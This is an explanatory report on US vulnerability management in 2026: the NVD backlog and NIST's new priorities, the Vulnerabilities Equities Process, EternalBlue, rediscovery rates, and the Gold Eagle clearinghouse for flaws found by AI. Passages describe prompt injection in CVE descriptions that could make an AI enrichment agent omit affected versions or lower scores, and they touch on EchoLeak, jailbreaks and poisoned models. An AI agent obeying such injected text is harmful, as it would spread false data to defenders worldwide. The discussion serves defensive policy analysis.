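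The pace also seems to have risen sharply in the autumn. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, counts just over 67,000 records by mid-September and forecasts 96,000 for the year. If the two counts are comparable, about 33,000 records appeared in two months, and the forecast was already out of date when the article was published. O'Flaherty attributes the growth to researchers using AI to find flaws.

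### Late work on exploited flaws

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. Federal civilian agencies have two weeks to fix a flaw once it is on the list. The inspector general examined 226 flaws that CISA had added between February 2024 and December 2025 and that NIST had not already analysed. NIST was late in enriching 34% of them, or about 77.

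NIST had not set a deadline for this work, so the inspector general chose one weekday as a reasonable time. A record finished on the second weekday therefore counts as late, although agencies would still have had most of their two weeks. The 34% figure does not distinguish such cases from delays of several weeks. It shows that NIST did not reliably put the most urgent flaws first, but it is weak evidence of how much harm the delays did. Agencies could already see from CISA's catalog that attackers were using these flaws.

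NIST's process page, last updated on 14 April 2026, now lists a target of one business day. On 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that its backlog contained no KEV flaws because it had always given them priority. This is compatible with the inspector general's finding, since NIST could have enriched all the KEV flaws but been late with a third of them.

### No plan, and two programmes

When the inspector general asked for the NVD's strategic plan, NIST's managers said there wasn't one and then began writing it. Part of the difficulty is that no law describes how NIST should run the NVD. NIST's lawyers argued that several laws together create a duty to maintain it, including one that requires the agency to operate a "clearinghouse" of information, but they conceded that no single statute explicitly requires the database. NIST accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations but disputed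 much of the reasoning.

CISA started its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024. It invited NIST to announce it jointly, but NIST did not take part. The two agencies then paid the same contractor to do much of the same work. The inspector general counted at least 21,000 duplicated tasks by the end of 2025 and estimated the waste at about $200,000.

NIST's refusal to use CISA's work probably did more harm to defenders than the duplicated work did to taxpayers. The NVD's software could not show who had supplied each piece of data, and NIST did not want CISA's work to appear under its own name, so it did without the data until March 2025 while the backlog grew. *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management*, by the former vulnerability-response official todb (2026), suggests that two programmes can also back each other up. In 2024 CISA was producing enriched records when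 NIST was barely producing any, which supports this view, but organisations whose tools read only the NVD did not benefit.

NIST also told its users little. From at least March to July 2025, its public dashboard showed wrong figures for records received and under analysis. In April 2024, more than 50 security professionals wrote to Congress and the Commerce Secretary asking for an investigation, and the letter's organiser said neither NIST nor the department replied. When the inspector general surveyed the signatories, 75% of those who responded said they relied less on the NVD than before, though 80% agreed it still provided unique data. People who signed a letter of complaint are more likely than most to be dissatisfied, so their agreement that the data is unique is the more informative result.

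### The change of April 2026

On 15 April 2026, about two weeks after the date on the inspector general's draft, NIST gave up trying to enrich every record. It now gives priority to three groups:

- flaws in CISA's KEV catalog
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software", as defined by Executive Order 14028, a 2021 order on cybersecurity.

NIST explained that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Flaws that don't meet its criteria for enrichment still get an entry in the NVD, but with the label "Lowest Priority". Anyone can email NIST to ask for one of them to be enriched, which it will do as resources allow. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws.

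NIST also moved all unprocessed records from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", which removed years of unfinished work from the queue without completing it. NIST may still enrich some of those records, but users waiting for them cannot count on it. The agency will no longer routinely add its own severity score when a record already has one, or reanalyse a record after every change.

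The change was reasonable given the volume. Analysts who work through a queue in order of arrival will spend time on obscure programs while serious flaws wait. But *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a blog post from the disclosure project disclose.io, points out that many security tools rely on the assumption that the NVD will eventually describe every flaw. Just Security warns of a two-tier system in which companies fill the gaps with their own judgments. Commercial firms already sell good information about flaws, but their coverage is uneven. The loss therefore falls mainly on small organisations that use less common software and cannot buy this information.

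Under the criteria, a flaw that is in neither federal nor critical software normally gets priority for enrichment only when CISA adds it to the KEV catalog. CISA does that after someone has exploited the flaw, so the first victims will have had to respond without the NVD's enrichment.

### The scare over CVE funding

The NVD also depends on the CVE list, which the non-profit MITRE Corporation runs for CISA. In April 2025, a MITRE executive warned the CVE Board that MITRE's contract to run the list was about to end. On the final night, CISA used an option to extend the contract, according to CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract*. If the list had stopped, the NVD would have lost its main source of new records, and makers, researchers and governments would have had no common way to name new flaws.

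CISA denied that money was the problem. In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, Hartman, its acting cybersecurity chief, described a "contract administration issue" that the agency had resolved before any lapse. But the extension lasted only 11 months, according to a repost of a CSO Online article on longform.social (2026), so many in the field expected another crisis in March 2026. CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract to remove that deadline. According to sources in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026), the programme seemed to have moved from discretionary funding to a protected line in CISA's budget. If so, the way CISA funded the programme was part of the weakness, even if money was available in April 2025.

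The scare gave other governments a reason to depend less on the US government. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reports that Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, said such an important service should not rest on a potential "single point of failure". ENISA was seeking a senior role in the CVE Program while building up European services alongside it.

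### Plans to rebuild the database

In August 2026, NIST published a request for information on modernising the NVD for the AI era, with comments due by 13 October. NIST asked which tasks AI could do and which should stay with people, according to TechInformed's *NIST considers automating its vulnerability database*. It also asked whether existing identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for such a system, as ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) notes.

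NIST has begun to build some of this. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, a tool that uses AI to help enrich records, and a revision of the product-naming format. In September the agency scheduled a webinar on an AI agent workflow for the NVD, including early results from its use there (NIST, *ITL AI Webinar*, 2026). Automating the product lists would help most, since they are the slowest part of the work. Participants at the CVE Program's July forum, however, said their workloads had risen sharply and automation had brought only limited relief.

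An AI agent that enriches records is also open to prompt injection. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* points out that attackers can influence the text of the CVE descriptions such an agent has to read. Hostile instructions in a description might make the agent leave out an affected version or lower a score, and scanners around the world would then repeat the error. The post also warns of false product names that look precise, and of models that learn to repeat earlier models' mistakes. It recommends published error rates, a way to appeal, and labels that separate AI-generated data from human-reviewed data. These safeguards would be useful, although the labels would not help much if scanners ignored them.

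In reply to NIST's request, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem, not just the NVD, in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, written on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute. Two months before the request, ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) had proposed creating a permanent council of users and publishing figures on the backlog and processing times. Those figures would need to cover low-priority records too, because NIST could handle KEV flaws well while neglecting everything else.

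CISA is trying to improve CVE records before they reach the NVD. In September it set out a framework covering governance, participation, data systems and the content of records, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*. If makers supplied product lists in a format NIST could use, analysts would have much less to add.

In November MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its recent CVE records had the wrong publication time and said it would retire the old system responsible in 2027 (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). Anyone who uses these times to measure delays at the NVD, or to check whether a Chinese database listed a flaw first, could get the wrong answer.

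### No early access, but slower defence

The NVD is a public database and gives the US government no early access to flaws. NIST says its analysts use only public material. The inspector general treats this as a limitation, since a maker's own severity score may draw on private information that the analysts don't have. US agencies learn of unpublished flaws by other routes, and a separate procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, governs whether they disclose them.

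Delays at the NVD help attackers. An attacker can start work on an exploit the day the maker publishes an advisory or a patch, but a defender first has to find out which machines have the flaw. Slow enrichment delays only the defender. Criminals and foreign intelligence services benefit, and in principle American agencies do too when their targets abroad rely on the NVD.

The damage from the backlog is hard to estimate. The inspector general argues that it makes serious flaws more likely to stay unfixed, but does not identify a break-in caused by a missing product list. Many organisations have other sources, including commercial products, CISA's Vulnrichment and ENISA's European database. The harm is probably greatest where a security team relies on one free scanner and nobody reads the advisories.

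The NVD's delays are also relevant to the evidence against China. Moriuchi and Ladd took late entries in CNNVD as a sign that the MSS was checking serious flaws for use in operations. But NIST was also late with many serious flaws, and a lapsed contract, a lack of money and poor planning are enough to explain its delays. Delay alone is therefore weak evidence of intent. The comparison is not exact, because CNNVD was late in listing flaws, while NIST was late in adding detail. CNNVD also later changed its dates, which NIST is not known to have done.

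### Do AI agents fall within the criteria?

Whether the NVD prioritizes a flaw in an AI agent depends largely on how NIST applies its definition of critical software. The definition covers software with at least one of several attributes, such as running with elevated privileges or having "direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources". An installed agent that runs commands and edits files seems to qualify easily.

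However, the product categories that Help Net Security lists include operating systems, web browsers, container environments and remote access tools, but not AI agents. NIST probably needs the list to limit the work, because the definition, read literally, would cover almost any program that opens a network connection. Analysts would therefore prioritize most installed agents if they followed the definition, but leave many of them out if they followed the list.

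Some agents could qualify through their parts. An agent built into a web browser might count as part of the browser, and the containers or remote-login tools that an agent uses are in listed categories. The list also includes libraries that listed software needs to run. But a flaw in an agent's own code does not qualify just because the agent uses a browser.

Flaws in a coding agent or office assistant also meet the criteria if a federal agency uses the product, whatever its category. This favours products from large companies that sell to the government over free agents that people install at home. NIST's process page does not explain how analysts find out what software federal agencies use, so outsiders may have trouble predicting which agents qualify.

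NIST prioritizes a flaw in any other agent only after attackers have exploited it and it has been added to the KEV catalog. The law that requires NIST to assign severity metrics to flaws in open-source software helps somewhat, but not with the most important detail, the list of affected products that scanners need. A flaw in an open-source agent could have a severity score from the agent's developers and still lack this list. New agents are also more likely than old programs to be missing from NIST's product dictionary, so their lists take longer to write.

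Enrichment matters less for hosted agents, so the month that the NVD took to analyse EchoLeak left nobody exposed. It matters more for installed agents, because a scanner that does not recognise the product cannot alert its owners to update.

The new criteria affect only flaws that have a CVE number. Ristig and Hill found many OpenClaw flaws without one. Those flaws were not even in the NVD's lowest-priority group, because flaws normally enter the database through CVE records.

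## How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw secret

When a US agency knows of a software flaw and the maker does not, the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for use in espionage, police work or military operations. "Equities" is government jargon for different agencies' interests in the outcome.

The government created the VEP in 2010 but kept it secret until 2014, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in an encryption library that many websites used, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had been exploiting it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that the government had a formal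 process "biased toward" disclosure.

That process had barely worked. Michael Daniel, who had advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, and it did so internally. A lawsuit forced the government to release the first charter in 2016. The Trump White House published a revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, on 15 November 2017.

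### Who decides, and how

Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy, Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through Defense, and the FBI through Justice. The NSA also runs the secretariat, although its hackers may lose the most from disclosure. A National Security Council official oversees the process. The board has no members from outside the government, which worried civil liberties groups when they saw the first charter.

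An agency must submit a flaw if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. It makes no difference whether the agency's own staff found the flaw or a contractor did. The process has these steps:

1. The agency sends the secretariat a description of the flaw, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other members within one business day. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
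3. If a member objects, specialists from the agencies try to settle the matter. If they fail, the board votes, and an agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
4. If the decision is to disclose, the agency normally tells the maker within seven business days.
5. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year until the flaw is disclosed, fixed or otherwise public. If an agency learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting it, members have one business day to decide again.

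The board can also choose an option between full disclosure and secrecy. It can warn selected organisations, limit how agencies use the flaw, or inform the maker by unspecified "indirect means".

The charter lists questions that members should weigh. The defensive questions include how widely people use the product, what access an attacker would need, how much damage an attack could do and how likely others are to find the flaw. Members should also consider whether the maker would fix it, and whether enough customers would install the fix to outweigh the risk of alerting attackers. The questions that bear on keeping the flaw secret include how useful it is for intelligence, law enforcement or military work, whether other means would work, and whether disclosure would expose sources and methods. Members should also weigh relations with companies and foreign partners.

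None of these questions has a fixed weight. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, but the members themselves judge whether there is one. Katie Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, doubts that they can measure the risk well. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggled to find out how many medical devices, banking machines and other products contained a piece of its code.

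### Flaws that never reach the board

A flaw is exempt from review if an agency buys it under a non-disclosure agreement or a foreign government shares it under an agreement restricting its use. The agency still has to report these flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn how many each agency has excluded.

The exemption for purchases is hard to defend as a security measure. Zero Day explains that a seller insists on secrecy when it wants to sell the same flaw to other customers. Somebody else may therefore already have the flaw, which is a strong reason to disclose it, but the board does not get to vote on whether to do so. The practical argument for the exemption is that sellers would go elsewhere if the government could disclose the flaws they sold it. But agencies could refuse to buy on those terms, or pay more for the right to disclose.

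The charter's definition of "publicly known" excludes many more flaws from the VEP. A flaw counts as publicly known once the product's maker knows about it, even if nobody else does. The VEP therefore doesn't cover flaws that a maker reports to CISA before it has a fix, or flaws that it shares through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse described in the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The board also doesn't review flaws that outside researchers report to an agency if the agency intends to disclose them quickly.

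This makes sense if the only question is whether to tell the maker, because the maker already knows. But an intelligence agency could still use such a flaw in the weeks or months before the maker fixes it, and the VEP would not require a vote on that. If the United States adopted a two-day reporting rule like China's, the reports would fall outside the VEP.

### One year of figures

Congress has required annual reports on the VEP since 2019. Under the law, as published by GovInfo, the Director of National Intelligence must tell the intelligence committees in a classified report how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they disclosed and how many were exempt. The Director must also publish an unclassified appendix with the number disclosed and the number known to have been patched.

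The only appendix released by early 2025 was the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which Senator Ron Wyden published. In the 2023 fiscal year, agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP. They had submitted 29 of these for the first time, and the board had kept the other ten secret in earlier years. The intelligence agencies do not track how many of the 39 have been patched, although the law requires the appendix to include that number.

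The appendix does not give the number of flaws submitted or kept, so readers cannot work out the share disclosed. Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that rate held for the 29 new flaws, agencies submitted at most 32 and kept no more than three. The ten old flaws released in one year would then be at least three years' worth of kept flaws. That is possible, but agencies may instead have been keeping more flaws than the 90% figure suggests.

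A high disclosure rate would be only modestly reassuring, because agencies could disclose dozens of minor flaws and keep the few that give access to the most valuable systems. The rate also leaves out exempt purchases. A Wyden aide told Zero Day that the public does not know how often agencies agree, how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones, or how many decisions are appealed.

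The ten old flaws still confirm that the US government keeps zero-days and that the board sometimes changes its mind. The appendix leaves out how long the government had held them and why the board changed its mind in 2023. If the reason was that other attackers had begun using the flaws, knowing this would help outsiders estimate how often two parties find the same one.

### EternalBlue

The standard example of a flaw that the government kept secret and that later leaked is the one behind EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows network file sharing. EternalBlue let an attacker take control of a computer remotely without the user doing anything. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years.

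The NSA lost control of EternalBlue through a leak. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) recounts that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing the agency's tools in 2016. Microsoft fixed the flaw EternalBlue exploited in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. In June, NotPetya used it and destroyed data at companies around the world. Flashpoint (2017) linked the public release of the VEP charter that November to these attacks.

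WannaCry struck two months after a patch was released, and its victims had not updated their computers. If the NSA had disclosed the flaw in 2012, owners would have had five years instead of two months to update or replace their machines, though the agency's defenders can argue that some would still have been unpatched. The attackers would also have had to write their own exploit, whereas the leak gave them one that professionals had tested for years.

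It is unclear whether the board ever reviewed this flaw. The NSA seems to have started using it when the VEP formally existed but was little used. If the NSA submitted the flaw after the government revived the process in 2014, the board would have had to reconsider it each year and would have decided to keep it secret every time. If the NSA did not submit it, one of the most dangerous flaws the government held never went through the process created for such cases.

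EternalBlue is better evidence about the danger of theft than about the chance of rediscovery, because the exploit leaked and nobody needed to find the Windows flaw independently. Theft can also expose many flaws at once, so keeping fifty flaws at one agency carries a different risk from spreading them across fifty agencies.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who released the charter, still defended keeping some flaws secret. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he wanted to use them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". The government may have no easier way into the systems of well-defended foreign spies and terrorists. Whether that benefit is worth the risk depends partly on how long a flaw is likely to stay secret.

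### How often do others find the same flaw?

The two best-known estimates date from 2017. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied about 200 zero-days and their exploits. They estimated that the flaws survived for 6.9 years on average, and that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them in a year. Zero Day notes that a flaw in RAND's data could also disappear when the maker unknowingly removed it in a new version.

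Herr, Schneier and Morris got a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They searched records of more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other software for cases in which two people had reported the same flaw. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws have more than one finder within a year.

If *r* is the chance that someone else finds a flaw in a given year, the chance that nobody does is 1 − *r*. Over *t* years, the chance that nobody finds it is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *t* times. The chance that somebody does is therefore

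1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

| Annual rate | Found within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6% | 16% | 25% | 34% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 15% | 39% | 56% | 68% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 20% | 49% | 67% | 79% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99% |

Even at RAND's rate, others would find about a third of the flaws an agency kept for seven years. At 20% a year, others would find most of them within four years. By the same formula, if an agency keeps ten flaws for one year at RAND's rate, there is a 44% chance that others find at least one, assuming the discoveries are independent.

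The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. RAND's flaws came from a private seller with a commercial reason to choose flaws that would last. RAND could also count a rediscovery only if the flaw became public, so it would have missed a foreign intelligence service that found one and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues studied products that many researchers examine for rewards, so duplicate reports are to be expected. The flaws an agency keeps are probably rediscovered more often than RAND's figure suggests, because that figure leaves out secret discoveries, but those in obscure equipment could well be rediscovered less often than Herr and colleagues found.

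The formula also assumes that *r* is the same for every flaw and every year. In practice, harder flaws take longer to find, so the table's long-term figures are somewhat too high for a collection that mixes easy and hard ones.

The rate at which attackers find the same flaws strongly affects the decision. Suppose a year's use of a flaw is worth *B* to the government, and an attacker who found it during that year would do harm *H*. If the chance of an attacker finding it is *r*, keeping it for the year makes sense only if *B* is greater than *r* × *H*. At 5.7%, the benefit has to exceed about one-eighteenth of the possible harm. At 20%, it has to exceed one-fifth, so the government should disclose many flaws that it could justify keeping at the lower rate.

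This overstates the danger in one respect, because the second finder may be a researcher who tells the maker. The public then comes to little harm, but the government still loses the use of the flaw. A higher rate of rediscovery therefore weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, whether the other finders are hostile or friendly.

### AI and the rate of rediscovery

AI is probably making rediscovery more common. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as models improve. The company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for the 90 days it used to give software makers. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, with exceptions for software that is hard to repair.

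Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, reached a similar view that month. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models have made it more likely that several parties, including malicious ones, will find the same flaw. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

Individual cases also show different people finding the same flaw. In October, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The security firm Calif had found it with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, had found it independently. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, complains that curl, the widely used data-transfer program he maintains, gets duplicate reports because more than one person runs the same tools on it.

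None of these sources gives a rate that could replace RAND's. Most of the evidence comes from flaws that AI found, often in open-source code that anyone can examine. An agency may hold flaws in closed products that fewer people can study, or flaws that current models miss. But the evidence clearly suggests that rediscovery is becoming more likely, especially for flaws that an agency finds with a commercial model, because others can use the same model to search for them.

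The yearly review now looks too slow. If the annual rate rose to the table's hypothetical 50%, the chance of rediscovery in one month would be about 5.6%, almost the same as RAND's figure for a whole year. The board would then have to review its kept flaws monthly to hold the risk between reviews at its 2017 level. Anthropic's new deadlines suggest that the company already considers three months too long to assume a flaw will stay secret.

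### Changing the process

Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the government must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations because AI will soon discover so many of them. Daniel was the White House adviser who described the VEP's early failures, and Jason Healey, now at Columbia University, has worked on cybersecurity at the White House and CISA. They are not hostile to the NSA, and they point out that its own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous.

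The number of flaws alone supports their argument. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in a year through a procedure in which officials from ten bodies can debate each one. A single Chinese laboratory, Z.ai, lists more than 2,000 unpublished flaws. If American agencies search on that scale, the board cannot review each flaw separately. It could let agencies disclose most of them automatically and meet only about those that somebody wants to keep secret. But an agency could also keep thousands of flaws secret while they await review, so the rule for undecided cases would matter a great deal.

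With a larger supply of flaws, an agency that can find a replacement in a week loses little by disclosing the one it has. But it could use the extra flaws to attack more targets, and the charter doesn't limit the total number it may keep.

Disclosure has become riskier too. Silvanovich thinks it is reasonable to assume that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Healey (2026) writes in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* that attackers now begin exploiting a flaw about three hours after its disclosure, down from ten months five years ago, and that organisations take 243 days on average to install a patch. An official could argue from these figures that disclosing a flaw hurts more people than keeping it secret.

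That argument works only if the flaw would otherwise stay secret. If others are likely to find it soon, disclosure risks attacks on people who haven't yet installed the patch, but secrecy risks attacks before there is a patch to install. The faster exploitation of patches is a good reason to prepare protections before disclosure, as OpenAI and its partners did for PHP, but a much weaker reason to keep the flaw secret for years.

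Only the reporting requirements for the process are in law, so a president can change the rest. After WannaCry, senators introduced the PATCH Act, which would have put the review board into law, but Congress did not pass it. Healey told Zero Day that he could imagine the Trump administration reversing the default, so that agencies kept flaws secret unless there was a reason to disclose them. If agencies significantly change how they decide which flaws to submit, they must tell the intelligence committees within 30 days, according to the text of the law on Congress.wiki, but the public might not find out.

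A task force of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, recommended expanding the VEP internationally, according to OODA Loop. An agreement among allies could cover the flaws they share with one another, which the American board cannot now review. Intelligence services would probably resist such an agreement because it would require them to tell foreign officials about some of their most closely guarded secrets.

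### Does the VEP cover AI agents?

The law defines a vulnerability as a weakness in an information system or its components that someone could exploit, or that could affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and the charter's definition is nearly the same. Ordinary software faults in an AI agent clearly qualify. If the NSA found a way to run commands on any computer with a particular coding agent installed, and the agent's maker did not know about it, the NSA would have to submit the flaw unless an exemption applied.

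A prompt injection attack like EchoLeak should also qualify, because it affected confidentiality. It is less clear whether an agency's discovery of wording that makes many agents obey an outsider would qualify. The better reading is that new wording counts as a new flaw if it defeats protections that makers believe are working, because the makers could act on the information. But an agency could call the weakness publicly known, since everyone in the field knows that agents are open to prompt injection, and treat the wording as just another way to exploit it.

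The charter also excludes some problems from the process, including the misuse of a product's available features and the discovery that a product has no security features by design. These exclusions seem meant for products like old industrial equipment that accepts commands from anyone. But an agency could also apply them to attacks on an AI agent that reads mail and acts on it, since these attacks use only the agent's normal abilities. The agency might then keep such a technique secret without a vote or a yearly review, and it might not appear even in the secret count of exempt flaws.

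If the board reviews a prompt injection technique, the charter's questions could favour keeping it secret. Members have to ask whether the maker is likely to fix the flaw, and the maker may only be able to fix prompt injection in part. Publishing a technique that nobody can fully block would help attackers. But the maker could still make the attack harder without publishing anything. The board's option of sharing protective measures without the details of the flaw suits this case well.

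Some weaknesses in the model itself fit the process better than others. A deliberately poisoned model fits well, because the maker can replace the file much as it would patch a program. A jailbreak is less likely to qualify, because it may not expose anyone's data. The charter's phrase "could be exploited" is broad enough to include jailbreaks, but the charter was written in 2017 for systems in which a flaw usually had a location and a fix.

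Agents also change how long a secret flaw stays useful. The operator of a hosted agent can replace the model or alter a filter at any time, and may break a secret attack without knowing it existed. RAND's average of 6.9 years is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular injection will work. A general method for writing injections could last much longer, because the agency could use it to generate a new attack after each change to the agent. The VEP reviews flaws one at a time, and it is unclear from the charter whether an agency would have to submit such a method or only the individual attacks it produces.

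## Gold Eagle and the flaws that AI models find

The VEP covers flaws that US agencies know about. In 2026, AI companies and their customers also learned of thousands of unpublished flaws, because the newest models can find them in almost any software. The US government responded by opening Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where companies can report these flaws. The government also asked AI developers for early access to their strongest models, which officials could use to look for flaws themselves.

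### How AI laboratories came to hold unpublished flaws

In 2024, Google's Project Zero reported the first previously unknown flaw found by an AI model, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank IAPS. Through most of 2025, such reports still numbered in the single or double digits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500 flaws in open-source software. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, found thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Some had been in the code for decades, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*.

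An attacker also needs an exploit, which can take a skilled person days or weeks to write. IAPS points out that researchers had already cut this time to hours using models older than Mythos.

Anthropic gave only chosen organisations access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its first partners included Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft. The CyberWire put the number of organisations at around 40, and ComplexDiscovery put it at roughly 50. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more in more than 15 countries, including power utilities, hospitals, telephone companies and hardware makers. By then, less than two months after the announcement, the model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The US government would need more than 250 years to disclose that many at the rate of the VEP's one published year, when agencies disclosed 39.

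Software makers' patches also suggest a surge. Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, counted about 1,090 new CVE numbers in Microsoft's November release, after about 1,400 in October. These totals do not separate the flaws AI found from the rest. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, concludes from disclosure and exploitation statistics that AI is measurably changing which types of flaws people find and how fast they find and exploit them.

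Attackers were using only one of the November flaws when Microsoft released the fixes. Childs thinks this is because AI is better at working backwards from a patch than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software. If he is right, software makers have an advantage for now, since Microsoft can run a model on source code that most attackers don't have. An intelligence agency with access to a top model might do better than other attackers, though it would usually lack the source code too.

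### Whom the laboratories tell

An AI laboratory that finds a flaw in someone else's product normally tells its maker, and Anthropic's disclosure policy sets a deadline after which the company publishes the flaw. CEPA's *What's the Best Way to Defend Against AI Hacking* credits Anthropic with restraint so far, but points out that it is fraught for a private company to decide whom to tell and when.

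A Glasswing partner that searches its own products may not need to tell anyone about a flaw until it has a fix, because it is the maker. But China's two-day rule covers foreign makers that do business in China, and several Glasswing partners sell there. Read literally, the rule requires Apple or Cisco to tell MIIT within two days about a flaw it finds in its own product with Mythos. It is not publicly known whether these companies do. ComplexDiscovery does not list China among the countries with new partners, but the Chinese government could still receive some of the model's findings through this rule.

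*IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026), an unsigned news digest, reports that the NSA, CISA and parts of the Defense Department were briefed on the model's full capabilities before the April announcement. It also reports that Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, warned that officials would soon have to discuss whether to tell makers about the flaws or keep them for offensive use.

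The CyberWire, citing Axios, wrote in April that the NSA was also using Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Particle.news' *Anthropic Expands Glasswing and Places Engineers Inside NSA* cites a *Financial Times* report that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to help it use the model. The NSA would not confirm whether the engineers had any role in live offensive missions. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) goes further and describes the agency's use of the model as offensive.

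These accounts are second-hand, but they agree that the NSA has the model. They are good evidence that the agency can search for flaws on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that it keeps the ones it finds, since an offensive team could also use Mythos to write exploits for flaws that are already public.

### The order and the clearinghouse

In early May, the administration met the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX to discuss Mythos. It then proposed that developers submit models for approval before release, as drug companies do with medicines, according to the University of Maryland. The order President Trump signed on 2 June was milder. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies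 that chose to take part. He had to consult the National Cyber Director, the director of CISA and, through the director of the NSA, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Defense Secretary).

Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates searches so that people do not scan the same code twice, finds and verifies flaws, decides which ones makers should repair first, and coordinates the distribution of patches. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War jointly manage Gold Eagle, which launched on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. It cannot make companies fix anything, and K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) stresses that the clearinghouse does not require them to report anything either.

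Reports arrive through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* calls the platform new, but GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes it as an existing CISA platform that Gold Eagle works within.

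Anyone may report a flaw through VINCE. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains that people can report anonymously or leave contact details if they want to join the discussion with the maker. Steptoe writes that all these reports go to Gold Eagle for triage. CISA's guidance, quoted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, distinguishes between AI-enabled reports, which Gold Eagle takes in and checks in bulk, and "traditional" disclosure, for which people should keep using VINCE, though in practice both kinds end up on the same platform.

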